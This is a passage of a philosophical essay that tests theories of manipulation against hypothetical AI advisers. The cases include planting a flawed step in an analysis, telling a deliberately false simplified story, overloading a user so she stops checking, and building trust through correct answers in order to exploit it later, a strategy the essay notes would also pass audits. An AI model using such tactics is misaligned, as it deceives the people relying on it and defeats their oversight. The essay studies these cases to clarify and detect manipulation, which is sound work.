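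Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree, sets this sort of justification aside. A person deciding whom to believe cannot appeal to a justification that exists only in the speaker's head. Burge himself grants that a hearer also has a "proprietary" justification, which does not depend on how good the source's own grounds are. Restated in those terms, the first premise is that everything Ana could draw on in making up her mind is the same in both cases, which is hard to deny.

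The second premise is close to a truism, but a defender of the bypassing account can dispute whether bypassing depends only on the target's thinking. Suppose a burglar alarm with a blind spot stays silent on Monday, when nobody comes, and on Tuesday, when a burglar walks through the blind spot. The alarm is in the same state on both nights, but the burglar bypassed it on Tuesday. A defender could say that the invalid step got past Ana's scrutiny in the same way.

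But the valid steps on the other pages Ana did not read bypassed her reason too. Similarly, a burglar who crosses an alarm's blind spot bypasses the alarm, and so does the owner's brother if he lets himself in with a key and happens to cross the same spot. The sound argument and the planted flaw differ in what got past Ana, and the defender cannot describe that difference without mentioning whether the step was valid or what the system knew about it.

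Someone could still reject the third premise by calling the planted flaw deception rather than manipulation. On this view, a liar supplies bad material but lets the victim reason with it as well as she can, which is a different wrong. The position is coherent, but it separates manipulation from deception more sharply than most people do. Several of the philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and Iago, their usual example of a manipulator, relies on it heavily. The bypassing account would also fail to cover the most obvious way for a system to use superior reasoning against somebody.

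One could instead call the sound argument manipulative but harmless. Every prescription would then be manipulative too, and we would need another word for what distinguishes the planted flaw from a prescription.

So the argument works against any account that considers only what goes on in the target's mind. A defender of the bypassing account can still try to show that the demanding reading set too high a standard for Ana, or widen the account to consider more than Ana.

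### Deference as an exercise of reason

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman agrees that the layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but he thinks Hardwig overlooked that the layperson may have second-order reasons, which are reasons for believing that the expert has good reasons. A person can assess these second-order reasons well or badly.

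In one of Goldman's examples, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of the passing cars. You are plausibly entitled to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You should stop believing him, and you can work that out without checking any of the cars. Burge and the philosopher Richard Foley think that people are entitled to trust a speaker by default, without evidence that he is reliable. Goldman does not settle that question, but he insists that evidence about the speaker can strengthen or destroy whatever entitlement the hearer started with.

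This suggests a reading between the two extremes, on which a person uses her reason if she either assesses the first-order reasons or defers because of second-order reasons that she has assessed. On this reading, a patient who trusts a qualified doctor uses her reason, but a follower who believes whatever his guru believes does not. The law treats expert witnesses in much the same way. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993, the governing American test for scientific testimony was whether its underlying principle was generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria, with peer review as another, and neither of these requires the judge to redo the science.

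Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help a novice choose between two experts, some more useful to Ana than others. If she listens to the experts argue, she may notice that one rebuts every point while the other never does, and infer that the first knows more, even if she cannot follow the substance. Goldman calls this indirect justification, since it rests on how the expert performs rather than on the truth of the premises. He warns that quick and smooth delivery is a poor guide to expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it whether or not they know the subject. Fluency is an even poorer guide when the expert is a language model, which can be fluent about nearly anything.

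She could also look for agreement among other experts, and for credentials, which Goldman treats as a kind of agreement. Agreement only helps if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and so does expert Y. Y's belief should make Ana more confident in H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

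If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right, even if Y is as reliable as X. So if Ana asks a second copy of the same system to review the first copy's analysis, she may learn very little, because whatever led the first copy to accept the invalid step will probably lead the second to accept it too.

The fourth kind of evidence concerns interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows nothing about oncology can use that evidence, but evidence of this kind helps less when the interests are obscure. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero uses the term "strategic expertise" for cases where experts may have interests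 that conflict with ours and we don't know which experts do. He points out that we can lack good grounds to trust someone without having good grounds to distrust her. Ana is in roughly this position, because she can find out which company sells the system, but less easily what the system is trying to achieve.

Goldman thinks that the fifth kind, the expert's record, may be the best. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's answers when they are given may still be able to judge the record, because claims can become checkable with time. Few people in the year 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something about the subject. Ana can check the system's forecasts about next quarter's rents this way, but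 she can't check its forecast for the next thirty years until it is too late to matter.

A person who has decided to trust a source must still decide how much to rely on her own view of the question. Raz and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski hold that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons, not merely add to them. The usual argument is that this makes one more accurate. If the system is right 95% of the time and Ana 70%, following her own opinion in one case out of ten, chosen no better than at random, lowers her accuracy from 95% to 92.5%. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers this view for AI systems and rejects it. He worries, among other things, that users who have often seen a system succeed will assume it has already taken their own reasons into account, and that a system may show none of the hesitation that sometimes reveals a human expert's doubt.

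Jennifer Lackey raises a different objection in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). If an expert's word defeats all of a person's other reasons, it would seem to defeat even any reasons she might have had to suspect the expert of abusing her trust. There is a limit to what people will accept, though. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper on outrageous expert judgments, describes a case in which trusted experts announce that it will rain millstones tomorrow. Most people feel that such an announcement is an excellent reason to doubt the experts. But this doubt protects them only against obviously false claims, which a sensible manipulative adviser would avoid.

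The argument from accuracy also depends on moving from trust in someone's beliefs to trust in her testimony. McMyler observes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski's initial cases are about belief and not testimony. In them, I trust how someone else forms her belief more than how I would form mine. In the case of the planted flaw, the system has correctly worked out that a step in the argument fails. Ana would be safe if she could adopt the system's view directly, but she has access only to what it tells her.

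Lange proposes that people treat an AI system's output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, they should defer to a system of proven reliability unless the question lies outside the domain in which it has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider. He wrote in 2025 that few systems would easily qualify for this sort of trust. If Ana's does, she should defer by his account both when she receives the sound argument and when she receives the one with the planted flaw, because none of the four exceptions need apply in either case.

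The reply therefore gives the defender only half of what they wanted. It explains why the sound argument respects Ana's reason even though she could not follow it, and it avoids the conclusion that doctors and expert witnesses bypass reason. But it also implies that the argument with the planted flaw did not bypass her reason, because her second-order reasons are the same in both cases. The system does seem to have turned those reasons against her, but it could only do so by relying on her to respond to them properly.

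### What a hundred correct answers prove

Trust built for later use is worse for this reply, because there the system supplies the second-order reasons on purpose. Bayes' theorem shows how little Ana can do about it. Call T the hypothesis that her adviser is building trust in order to abuse it, and H the hypothesis that it is honest. Before she has any experience of the adviser, she puts the probability of T at 1% and that of H at 99%. Suppose that either sort of adviser gets each checkable question right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The probability of 100 correct answers in a row, which we can call E, is then 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 0.133, on both hypotheses. So

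P(T | E) = (0.133 × 0.01) / (0.133 × 0.01 + 0.133 × 0.99) = 0.01.

The 1% does not change, because evidence that is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true does not bear on it. The figure of 0.133 cancels, so the result would be the same whatever the advisers' accuracy, provided they were equally accurate, and even after ten thousand answers. The same mathematics underlies Goldman's point about experts who copy one another.

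The record is still good evidence of competence. Suppose Ana had also considered a mediocre but honest adviser who is right only nine times in ten, and had given this possibility 50%, a better honest adviser 49% and the trust-builder 1%. A hundred correct answers all but eliminate the mediocre adviser. The other two hypotheses gain its probability in proportion to their own, so the trust-builder rises from 1% to 2%. If the trust-builder takes more care than an honest adviser would, the record is even slight evidence against honesty. For example, if the trust-builder is right 99.9% of the time and the honest adviser 98%, and the mediocre adviser is left out, a hundred correct answers raise the probability of the trust-builder from 1% to about 6%.

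The final claim might help Ana. Suppose a trust-builder is certain to make some momentous claim that she cannot check, while an honest adviser has only a 5% chance of doing so in the same period. When the claim arrives, the probability of T rises from 1% to about 17%, which is reason enough to hire a second adviser before selling anything. But this works only if the claim stands out. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a forum post, describes a politician whose AI system falsely tells her that a longtime aide is undermining her. The lie is no more suspicious than the many surprising things the AI has told her before, which were true. When she ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Half a dozen other sources support the story about the aide, but all of them lead back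 to the same AI.

The politician and Ana might reason without error and still be deceived. Ana may be making a mistake if she treats the record as proof of good faith, because it only proves competence. But even if she avoids that mistake and keeps the probability of T at exactly 1%, she will still think it 99% likely that her adviser is honest, and will usually accept what it tells her. Her second-order reasons for deferring are good. So if deferring on good second-order reasons is a use of reason, the system does not bypass her reason, even when it finally makes the claim it spent a year preparing her to accept. Gorin's Trust Me raised this difficulty.

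### Responsiveness over the whole chain

The remaining option is to look beyond Ana's thinking, and the theory of moral responsibility offers a way to do this. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza start from the proposal that a person has the kind of control that responsibility requires when her action comes from her own reasons-responsive "mechanism". By "mechanism" they mean only the way the action came about.

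Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the idea with a car. He steers it to the right, and it goes right. Without his knowledge, the steering is broken so that the car would have gone right whatever he did. He still guided it to the right, which he would not have done if he had sneezed and jerked the wheel. To find out whether someone has this sort of control, we keep fixed the way she actually came to act and ask whether, in a suitable range of situations, she would have acted differently if there had been good reason to. In cases like Frankfurt's, where Jones decides for himself while Black's equipment stands idle, the equipment plays no part in the decision, so we leave it out when we ask how Jones would have responded.

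Fischer distinguishes recognising reasons from reacting to them, which means choosing in accordance with the reasons one has recognised. A man who sees exactly why he should stop drinking but pours another glass recognises the reasons without reacting to them.

Applied to beliefs instead of actions, the test is whether Ana's belief would have changed had the reasons been different. If we apply it to Ana alone, it doesn't distinguish the sound argument from the matched one with the planted flaw. In both cases she reads four pages, trusts a source with a good record, and would have accepted the analysis even if some other page had contained a mistake.

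The test can also be applied to the whole chain, from the facts about property through the system to Ana. When she receives the sound argument, her belief does respond to the facts, just as a driver's belief about how much petrol she has responds to the tank through the gauge. If property had been a good investment, the system would have worked that out and told her. With the planted flaw, the chain breaks between what the system has worked out and what it sends her. In Fischer's terms, the system recognises that the step fails but does not react by removing it. With the trained-in error, the chain breaks earlier, because nothing in the system recognises the fault.

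This version of the bypassing account therefore separates the matched pair without mentioning anything Ana could have noticed. It also requires us to decide what her belief should respond to. When the flaw is planted, her acceptance of the argument does not respond to whether the argument is valid, but her belief that the fund should sell may still respond to the facts. If the system would have argued for the sale whatever the facts were, she would have ended up believing in it regardless. If the system used a bad step as a shortcut to a conclusion it would only have recommended if true, her belief about selling still follows the facts, as it does by design with the false simplification. To know which kind of planted flaw Ana has received, we need to know what the system would have told her in other circumstances.

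An unresponsive chain is not enough for manipulation. Suppose a doctor who learned from an out-of-date textbook prescribes a drug that no longer works. Her patient would have believed in the drug whatever the recent trials showed, but she is mistaken, not manipulative. The defender could exclude her by requiring the influencer to break the chain deliberately. The account would then closely resemble Gorin's later definition, on which manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. The trained-in error would also no longer count as manipulation, at least by the system.

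A responsive chain is also not enough to make an influence innocent. Fischer admits that secret electronic stimulation of the brain could make someone respond to reasons correctly. Similarly, if an AI system always aimed at what was best for Ana's fund, and used whatever trick would get her to do it, her beliefs would follow the facts closely. Fischer handles the brain case by requiring that the mechanism be the agent's own, which on his view depends on her having certain beliefs.

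It is unclear how this requirement applies to an adviser. Perhaps Ana makes the system part of how she forms beliefs, as an accountant does with a spreadsheet. But she believes the system is an honest adviser, and in the case of the planted flaw it isn't. If she must be right about its honesty to own the mechanism, ownership again depends on facts about the system. If she doesn't have to be right, she owns the mechanism in both cases.

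A critic may also complain that this is no longer an account of bypassing anybody's reason. The account was attractive because it explained manipulation as bypassing something in the victim. But on the whole-chain reading, nothing in Ana differs between the case where the system manipulates her and the case where it doesn't. A defender can answer that reasoning often involves more than one person, as Burge's view of testimony suggests, and that a person who depends on others has an interest in how well the whole arrangement works. This answer is reasonable, but anyone who gives it accepts the conclusion of the matched-pair argument.

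### Verdicts on the seven cases

The table shows, for each reading, whether the system bypassed Ana's reason and so manipulated her. The whole-chain column uses the simple version of the test, which has no condition about the influencer's intentions.

| Case | Any conscious weighing | First-order reasons | Second-order reasons allowed | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | No | Yes | No | No |
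| Planted flaw | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| False simplification | No | Yes | No | Yes for the story, no for the conclusion |
| Argument chosen for effect | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained-in error | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trust built for later use | No | Only at the final claim | No | At most at the final claim |
| Overload | No | Yes | Yes, if she defers from exhaustion | No |

The false simplification is manipulation on the first-order reading because the considerations Ana weighs are not the ones that support the sale. She can follow the story, but she can't check whether it is true. When the system chooses the argument for its effect, the chain is unresponsive to reasons even though the argument is sound, because Ana would probably have accepted a bad argument too if the system had sent one.

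In the case of trust built for later use, the year of advice easily passes the whole-chain test, because the system has to be right to earn Ana's trust and so what it tells her follows the facts closely. The final claim fails the test only if the system would have made it whether or not it was true. But most people think the manipulation began well before the final claim.

Overload is the case in which the system most plainly interferes with Ana's thinking, because it sends so much material in order to stop her checking. Yet the whole-chain reading implies that nothing is wrong, since everything the system sends is true and it would have sent different truths if the facts had been different. The second-order reading gives a better answer. If Ana stopped checking because she had looked at the system's record and found it good, she would still be using her reason. In the case as described,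 she stops because she is worn out, so she defers without having assessed any reason to do so.

Some of the readings are easier to apply than others. For the first two, we need to know only what Ana thought about and what she checked, which we could learn by asking her or looking at her notes. For the second-order reading, we also need to know what she had learned about the system and whether she relied on it. That is harder to find out, but it is still a question about her, so an auditor could answer it without examining the system.

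On the whole-chain reading, someone has to find out what the system would have said if the facts had been different. This is easier with an AI adviser than a human one, because an auditor can run the AI again. She could give it market data from a period in which property did well, conceal the dates, and see whether it still recommends selling. If it does, she has good evidence that its advice doesn't depend on the facts. She doesn't need to understand the 400 pages, since she already knows how the market turned out. The same test might reveal an error that came from training, but it would not show whether the system knew that a particular step was invalid. That would require a way to find out what an AI system takes to be true.

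The test is weakest against a system that is building trust, because such a system has every reason to answer correctly whenever someone might be able to check, and an auditor who asks questions with known answers can check. The system would then be as likely as an honest one to do well, so an auditor who started with a 1% suspicion that it was dishonest should still have a 1% suspicion after the audit.

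## Manipulation as trickery: whose standards, and whose intention

Someone who found out about the planted flaw would probably complain that the system tried to make Ana believe something false, not that it bypassed her reason. The trickery account starts from this complaint and extends it beyond beliefs. It holds that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or feeling, or a misplaced sense of what matters.

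Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gave the account its standard form. He compares belief, desire and emotion to levers that a manipulator can operate, and holds that there are norms or ideals for each. To act manipulatively, on his definition, is to try to make another person's states of mind violate these norms. Strictly, it is to try to move them further from the ideals than they already are, because few people have ideal beliefs to start with. The ideals he describes are these:

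- A belief should be true.
- A person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation.
- Her desires should match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do.
- An emotion should be appropriate, which requires among other things that the belief behind it is true, and it should make things stand out only as much as their importance warrants.

Iago violates most of these ideals. He drops hints until Othello treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence of adultery, and he stirs up a jealousy that would be appropriate only if the suspicion were true. Temptation violates the ideal for desire, as when Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn the stones into bread. According to one story, B. F. Skinner's students also violated it, by paying attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. They gave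 him a desire that matched nothing he believed about where to stand.

A guilt trip aims at guilt that the person has no reason to feel. *Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis that defends a version of the trickery account, contrasts guilt trips with making someone feel guilty about harm she has done. In its example of a guilt trip, a man handing out flyers tells a passer-by to take one so that he can get paid. She did nothing wrong by refusing, but she feels bad and takes the flyer.

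This account avoids several false positives of the bypassing account because it classifies an influence by its direction rather than its route. Suppose you describe starving children in vivid detail so that your listener gives their suffering the weight you think it deserves. Noggle does not count this as manipulation, even though you are appealing to her feelings. Nor does he object to a psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what the patient already believes she has reason to do. For the same reason, the frightening pictures of what smoking does to people are not manipulative, provided that whoever chose them thought the fear proportionate.

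Claudia Mills's formula, on which manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones, comes to nearly the same thing for beliefs. It leaves out people who offer no reasons, such as Skinner's students. It also has trouble with omissions. In *Manipulation and Influence*, Bill and Ben are colleagues in line for the same promotion. Bill gives Ben several good reasons to leave the company, such as his long commute, but never mentions that Ben might be promoted. Although the reasons are good, Bill violates the ideal for attention by keeping a relevant fact out of Ben's mind. But a job applicant who doesn't mention her weaknesses to an interviewer violates it too. Mills thinks that people usually have no duty to present both sides, and a defender of the attention ideal needs some such limit to avoid condemning most advocacy.

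Anne Barnhill adds that a manipulated person falls short of the ideals in ways that are "typically not in her self-interest", or that probably don't serve it in the situation at hand. This condition fits the victims of con artists, but Ana is a trustee. If the system tricks her into a ruinous sale, the pensioners lose their money and she may well keep her job. The word "typically" probably lets the definition cover her case, since people who accept bad arguments are typically worse off for it, but the condition then excludes very little.

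### Pressure and weakness of will

Some manipulation seems to involve no trick. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he has made. Carola may be right to believe him, and her alarm may be proportionate to the threat.

Noggle's 1996 paper has an answer for milder cases. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. Gretel already knew what he wanted. He aims to make her give his preference more weight than she should, given their agreement, so he is trying to produce a fault in her emotions. This answer doesn't obviously help with Carola, whose emotions are as they should be.

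He later proposed a broader theory, the Mistake Account. According to *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically (against her own judgment about what is best). Parents who give in to a teenager's nagging and hand over a phone they still think he shouldn't have are making a mistake, even if all their beliefs are true. Trickery induces mistaken attitudes and pressure induces mistaken choices, so manipulation in general is influence that works by inducing a mistake. He defended this theory in a 2025 book and sets out its main elements again in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

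Shlomo Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open. Some cases support his doubt. In *Manipulation and Influence*, a child badgers his father for a toy day after day until the father buys it to shut him up. The father may have correctly judged that peace and quiet is now worth the cost of the toy. If so, the child has got his way by changing what it is best for his father to do. Carola may likewise judge that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband. Emotional blackmail is about as clear an example of manipulation as there is, and it would be strange if Mark stopped manipulating Carola whenever she thought clearly about her options. This counts against the reply that a sensible surrender isn't manipulation and belongs with threats and hard bargaining.

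So the account probably misses some manipulation by pressure. This matters less for Ana, because none of her seven cases relies on threats or nagging, though the overload case relies on wearing her out.

### Whose standard makes a belief faulty

Calling a belief or an emotion faulty requires a standard. Noggle considers three standards, which are the correct one (whatever it is), the target's own and the influencer's, and he chooses the influencer's. His main reason is a parallel with lying. Someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying, while someone who asserts what he believes is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. Noggle also wants people to be able to obey a rule against manipulation. An influencer may not know what is really relevant, or what the other person considers ideal, but she knows what she thinks, so at least one person can always tell whether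 a manipulative act has occurred.

His example of two rivals at dinner counts against judging manipulation by the target's own standard. Both rivals hope to win over the same person, and one of them, a chemist, annoys that person by talking at length about his work. The other mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that it will get him talking. The chemist may be grateful for such relevant news, so nothing has gone wrong by his own standard, but his rival has manipulated him.

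By the influencer's standard, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone, as long as he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this awkward consequence. What the racist does may be worse than manipulation, but Noggle thinks we should criticise it as racism. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which depends on whether the belief, emotion or reason really is faulty. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

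Planting the flaw is manipulative by both standards, because the system thinks the step is invalid and it is. This is true even if the fund really should sell, since Ana comes to believe that this analysis supports the sale, and it doesn't. The standards would give different verdicts if the system inserted a step that it thought was invalid but was actually valid. Like a liar who tells the truth by accident, the system would have tried to trick Ana and failed. Noggle would say that it acted manipulatively. On an objective standard, Ana's new belief is not faulty, so she has not been the victim of anything.

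The disagreement over the trained-in error is more serious. The argument is bad, but the system takes it to be good. By its own standard, the system is leading Ana towards the truth, so it is not manipulating her, just as a doctor who relies on an out-of-date textbook is not manipulating his patient. By an objective standard, she has acquired a faulty belief, and whether she has been manipulated depends on what else the account requires. If it requires only that the system meant to influence her, the doctor is a manipulator too, as is anyone who sincerely gives bad advice. Hanna's own proposal requires non-rational means, and it is unclear whether an argument that merely looks valid counts as one. The system does seem to differ from the doctor, because training favoured this sort of argument for the approval it won, but neither standard takes account of how the system came to use the argument.

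Capability asymmetry weakens the practical case for both standards. The influencer can always apply its own standard, which is convenient if the rule is for the influencer to follow, as Anthropic's constitution is for Claude. That doesn't help Ana, because only the system she is worried about knows whether it meets that standard. She can't apply the objective standard either, since she would hardly need protection if she could tell which steps were invalid. If the system judges arguments better than any human, its private opinion of a step may be the best evidence of whether the step is valid. As such systems become more reliable, the two standards will give different results for arguments less often.

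They may still differ on emotions and desires, because a system can reason very well and still have peculiar ideals for people. A companion app's training might, for example, lead it to believe that users ought to feel lonely if they haven't talked to it for a day. It would then be sincere when it made a user feel lonely. Noggle would have to treat the app like the sincere racist, as harmful but not manipulative, and many people would find that hard to believe of an app that keeps its customers by making them miserable. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that an account of this kind has to take into account whether the influencer's beliefs about the other person's ideal state are valid.

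### False beliefs that lead to true conclusions

In the false simplification case, the system tells Ana a story that it knows to be false in detail, intending her to believe it. Noggle defines direct deception as asserting something one does not believe in order to get someone else to believe it, and he counts all direct deception as manipulation. So this is manipulation by the system's own standard, and also by an objective one, because the details are false. But by the same reasoning, a teacher who says that electrons circle the nucleus like planets seems to be manipulating students. So do doctors who call anticoagulants "blood thinners", since these drugs slow clotting and do not thin the blood.

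Noggle's qualification, that manipulators try to make people fall *further* short of the ideals, offers one way to avoid counting these teachers as manipulators. A pupil who knew nothing about atoms now has several true beliefs and one false one, and his teacher can reasonably think this an improvement. But if we judge by the overall effect, we must also excuse the system and anyone who tells a useful lie in a good cause, whereas if we judge each belief separately, the teacher counts as a manipulator.

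It is better to ask what the speaker wants the listener to believe. The doctor does not care whether her patient has any view about how thick his blood is, and would be just as happy if he took "blood thinner" as a rough label. The teacher would probably be delighted if a bright pupil asked what was wrong with the picture. The system, as described, needs Ana to believe the story so that she will sell. If she asked whether it was accurate, an honest answer might stop her from selling. So the system is trying to produce a false belief, whereas the doctor and the teacher generally are not.

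Some teachers surely do want their pupils to take the planets literally, and on this account they are guilty of minor trickery. That result seems tolerable, because the pupil loses little and will hear the correction in a few years. Ana, however, may use the false details elsewhere. If the story attributes falling office rents to people working from home, when the system's real reasons concern interest rates, she might also turn down a sound investment in a commuter railway.

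Even if every explanation simple enough for Ana to follow is false somewhere, as a defender of the system might argue, the system can still tell her in one sentence that its story is a simplification and that the real reasons are too complicated to fit into it. It then no longer needs her to believe the details. If it leaves that sentence out because she would refuse to sell after hearing it, it is relying on her mistake.

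### Manipulating people into doing the right thing

Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator wants someone to do what he believes she has good reason to do. If manipulators always lead people away from what the manipulators themselves consider ideal, it is hard to see how anyone could manipulate a person into doing the right thing.

The best reply is that the ideals govern beliefs, attention, desires and emotions, not behaviour directly. Gorin's objection wrongly assumes that trying to make someone fall short of the ideals amounts to trying to make her act against good reasons. In the false simplification, for example, the system thinks Ana should sell, but it gets her to sell through beliefs it considers false. Ms. Jackson's doctor similarly thinks she should go without the treatment, but to bring this about he makes one figure seem more important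 than he thinks it is. According to Klenk, Noggle himself wrote in 2018 that paternalistic manipulation fails to draw the person's attention to facts that are "true and relevant" to her decision.

Klenk is not satisfied with this. He imagines a cafeteria manager who arranges the food so that pupils will eat more of the healthy dishes. The manager may accept that they will choose the salad for a poor reason, but that is a side effect, not his aim. Klenk thinks the same is true of paternalistic manipulators generally.

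However, a plan can succeed without its side effects. The doctor's plan fails unless Ms. Jackson gives too much weight to the 10 per cent of patients who die, so her error is his means rather than a side effect, and people intend the means they choose. The cafeteria case is less clear. If the manager thinks the salad deserves more attention than the pupils give it, then on Noggle's view he is moving their attention towards the ideal and not manipulating them. Some people will find this too lenient, but it is hardly absurd.

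The reply works only where the influencer wants the target to be in some faulty state, and it is less obvious that there is such a state when a manipulator uses good arguments. Klenk's example is a politician who wins an election by arguing well for environmental protection, which she doesn't care about. If her voters are in a faulty state, it is their belief that she means what she says. A false belief of this kind is enough to condemn building someone's trust in order to use it later. The system wants Ana to believe that it is advising her in good faith, and it isn't, so it is tricking her from its first accurate forecast onwards, a conclusion the bypassing account could not support.

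Klenk suspects that explanations of this sort are circular. If the voters' fault is that they broke a norm against acting on disingenuous influence, then manipulating someone means trying to make them violate a norm against being manipulated. But the defender doesn't need that norm. "This system is advising me in good faith" is a false belief, and we can explain what is wrong with it without mentioning manipulation. The junior colleague whose manager mistakes her ambition for loyalty is a harder case. If she is trying to give him that impression, the account counts her as a manipulator too. Perhaps she is one, in a small way, though she manipulates his opinion of her and not his decisions.

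On the trickery account, the argument chosen for effect is not manipulative by either standard, unless the system also wants Ana to have a false idea of why it picked this argument. The argument is sound, the system believes it is sound, and Ana ends up with a true belief for a good reason.

### Too much truth

Noggle says a manipulator can flood a person's attention with so much irrelevant information that she cannot concentrate on what is relevant, which is very like the overload case. If the system pads its reports with trivia, it plainly violates the ideal for attention. The fault is harder to identify if every page bears on the sale. Under the ideal as stated, Ana should attend to everything that is true and relevant, so a system that sends her more relevant truths seems to be helping. But nobody could meet that ideal. A more sensible version is that she should spend the time she has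 on whatever matters most. The flood of pages leads her away from this by making her give up, when checking a few well-chosen pages would be a better use of her time.

Judging the system by its own standard raises a further difficulty. If the system is certain that the analysis contains no mistakes, it will regard Ana's checking as a waste of time and believe that wearing her out frees her to do something more useful. Noggle might then have to say that it did not manipulate her. The Mistake Account may do better here. If Ana stops from tiredness while still believing that she ought to go on, she acts against her own judgment, and the system has induced that mistake whatever it thinks of her checking. Michael Cholbi similarly suggests that manipulation can wear down people's resistance until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

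The verdicts in the table are based on the assumption that the system can have the intentions the account requires, and the false simplification is judged belief by belief.

| Case | The system's own standard | An objective standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | No | No |
| Planted flaw | Yes | Yes |
| False simplification | Yes | Yes |
| Argument chosen for effect | No | No |
| Trained-in error | No | Yes, if it is enough that the system meant to influence her |
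| Trust built for later use | Yes, from the start | Yes, from the start |
| Overload | Yes, unless it thinks her checking worthless | Yes, if her checking was worth doing |

### Can an AI system intend to trick someone?

Noggle says that a manipulative act needs "a certain kind of insincere, conniving intention". A sceptic can argue that no language model has one. A model computes which words should come next, after training that made some outputs more likely than others. Insincerity requires presenting as true something one does not believe, and the sceptic holds that a model believes nothing. On this view, a model's output may mislead people without any intention to mislead, as a mirage does.

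If the sceptic is right, the trickery account finds no manipulation by AI systems, not even in the planted flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says many people are likely to find this unappealing and lists several alternatives. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors hold that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, without any intention, but they admit that such a view needs limits. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short version of their argument, someone floods a man called Daniel with a sudden desire to get drunk and relive an old romance. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him.

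Sven Nyholm instead speaks of "manipulation-like" influence. This avoids a dispute about machine minds but leaves most of the problem unsolved, because someone in Ana's position still has to know which of a machine's influences resemble manipulation and which resemble honest advice.

We can also trace the intention back to the designers. This works well for a chatbot that criminals have built to run a scam. It works badly for the planted flaw if the designers wanted honest advice and took every care to get it, since they never intended Ana to believe anything false. Marcia Baron has argued that manipulation doesn't require a full intention to mislead, and that aiming to get one's way while being reckless about how is enough. Her proposal would cover careless designers, and so perhaps the trained-in error, but not careful designers whose system learned to plant flaws anyway.

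A better response to the sceptic is to ask how much intention trickery needs. Klenk points out that the account leaves it unclear whether the manipulator must aim at a faulty state of mind as such, or only at a particular state of mind that happens to be faulty. The account should require only the second, because a swindler who says he is a policeman wants his victim to believe it, and would be no less pleased if it were true. Noggle's own definition of direct deception requires only that the speaker does not believe what he asserts, and that he asserts it in order to be believed. By analogy, a system tricks Ana if it rejects a step in its own calculations and shows her that step so that she will accept it. Neither condition mentions malice or consciousness.

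Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on both conditions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions for having internal representations set by the main philosophical theories. They found the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have the robust dispositions to act that go with beliefs, desires and intentions. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues define intention formally and apply the definition to language models based on their behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if another action would have suited it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

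This idea suggests experiments on Ana's system. If it sends 4,000 pages to a trustee who checks and only 40 to one who has already stopped checking, it probably sends the extra pages to stop her from checking. If it leaves out the invalid step whenever it predicts that she will agree without it, the step is there to win her agreement. Someone who thinks that intentions require consciousness will say that these results show only a resemblance to intention, but must then either conclude that the planted flaw isn't manipulation or give up the claim that trickery requires intention of that kind. The second seems much more plausible, because the planted flaw is one of the clearest of the seven cases.

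### Finding out what the system holds true

Noggle concedes that even among people, it is hard to tell in practice whether someone has acted manipulatively. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. Noggle concludes that we would do better to encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than to set up a system of punishment. He notes the odd result that we are best able to detect manipulation by friends and family, whom we are least inclined to punish.

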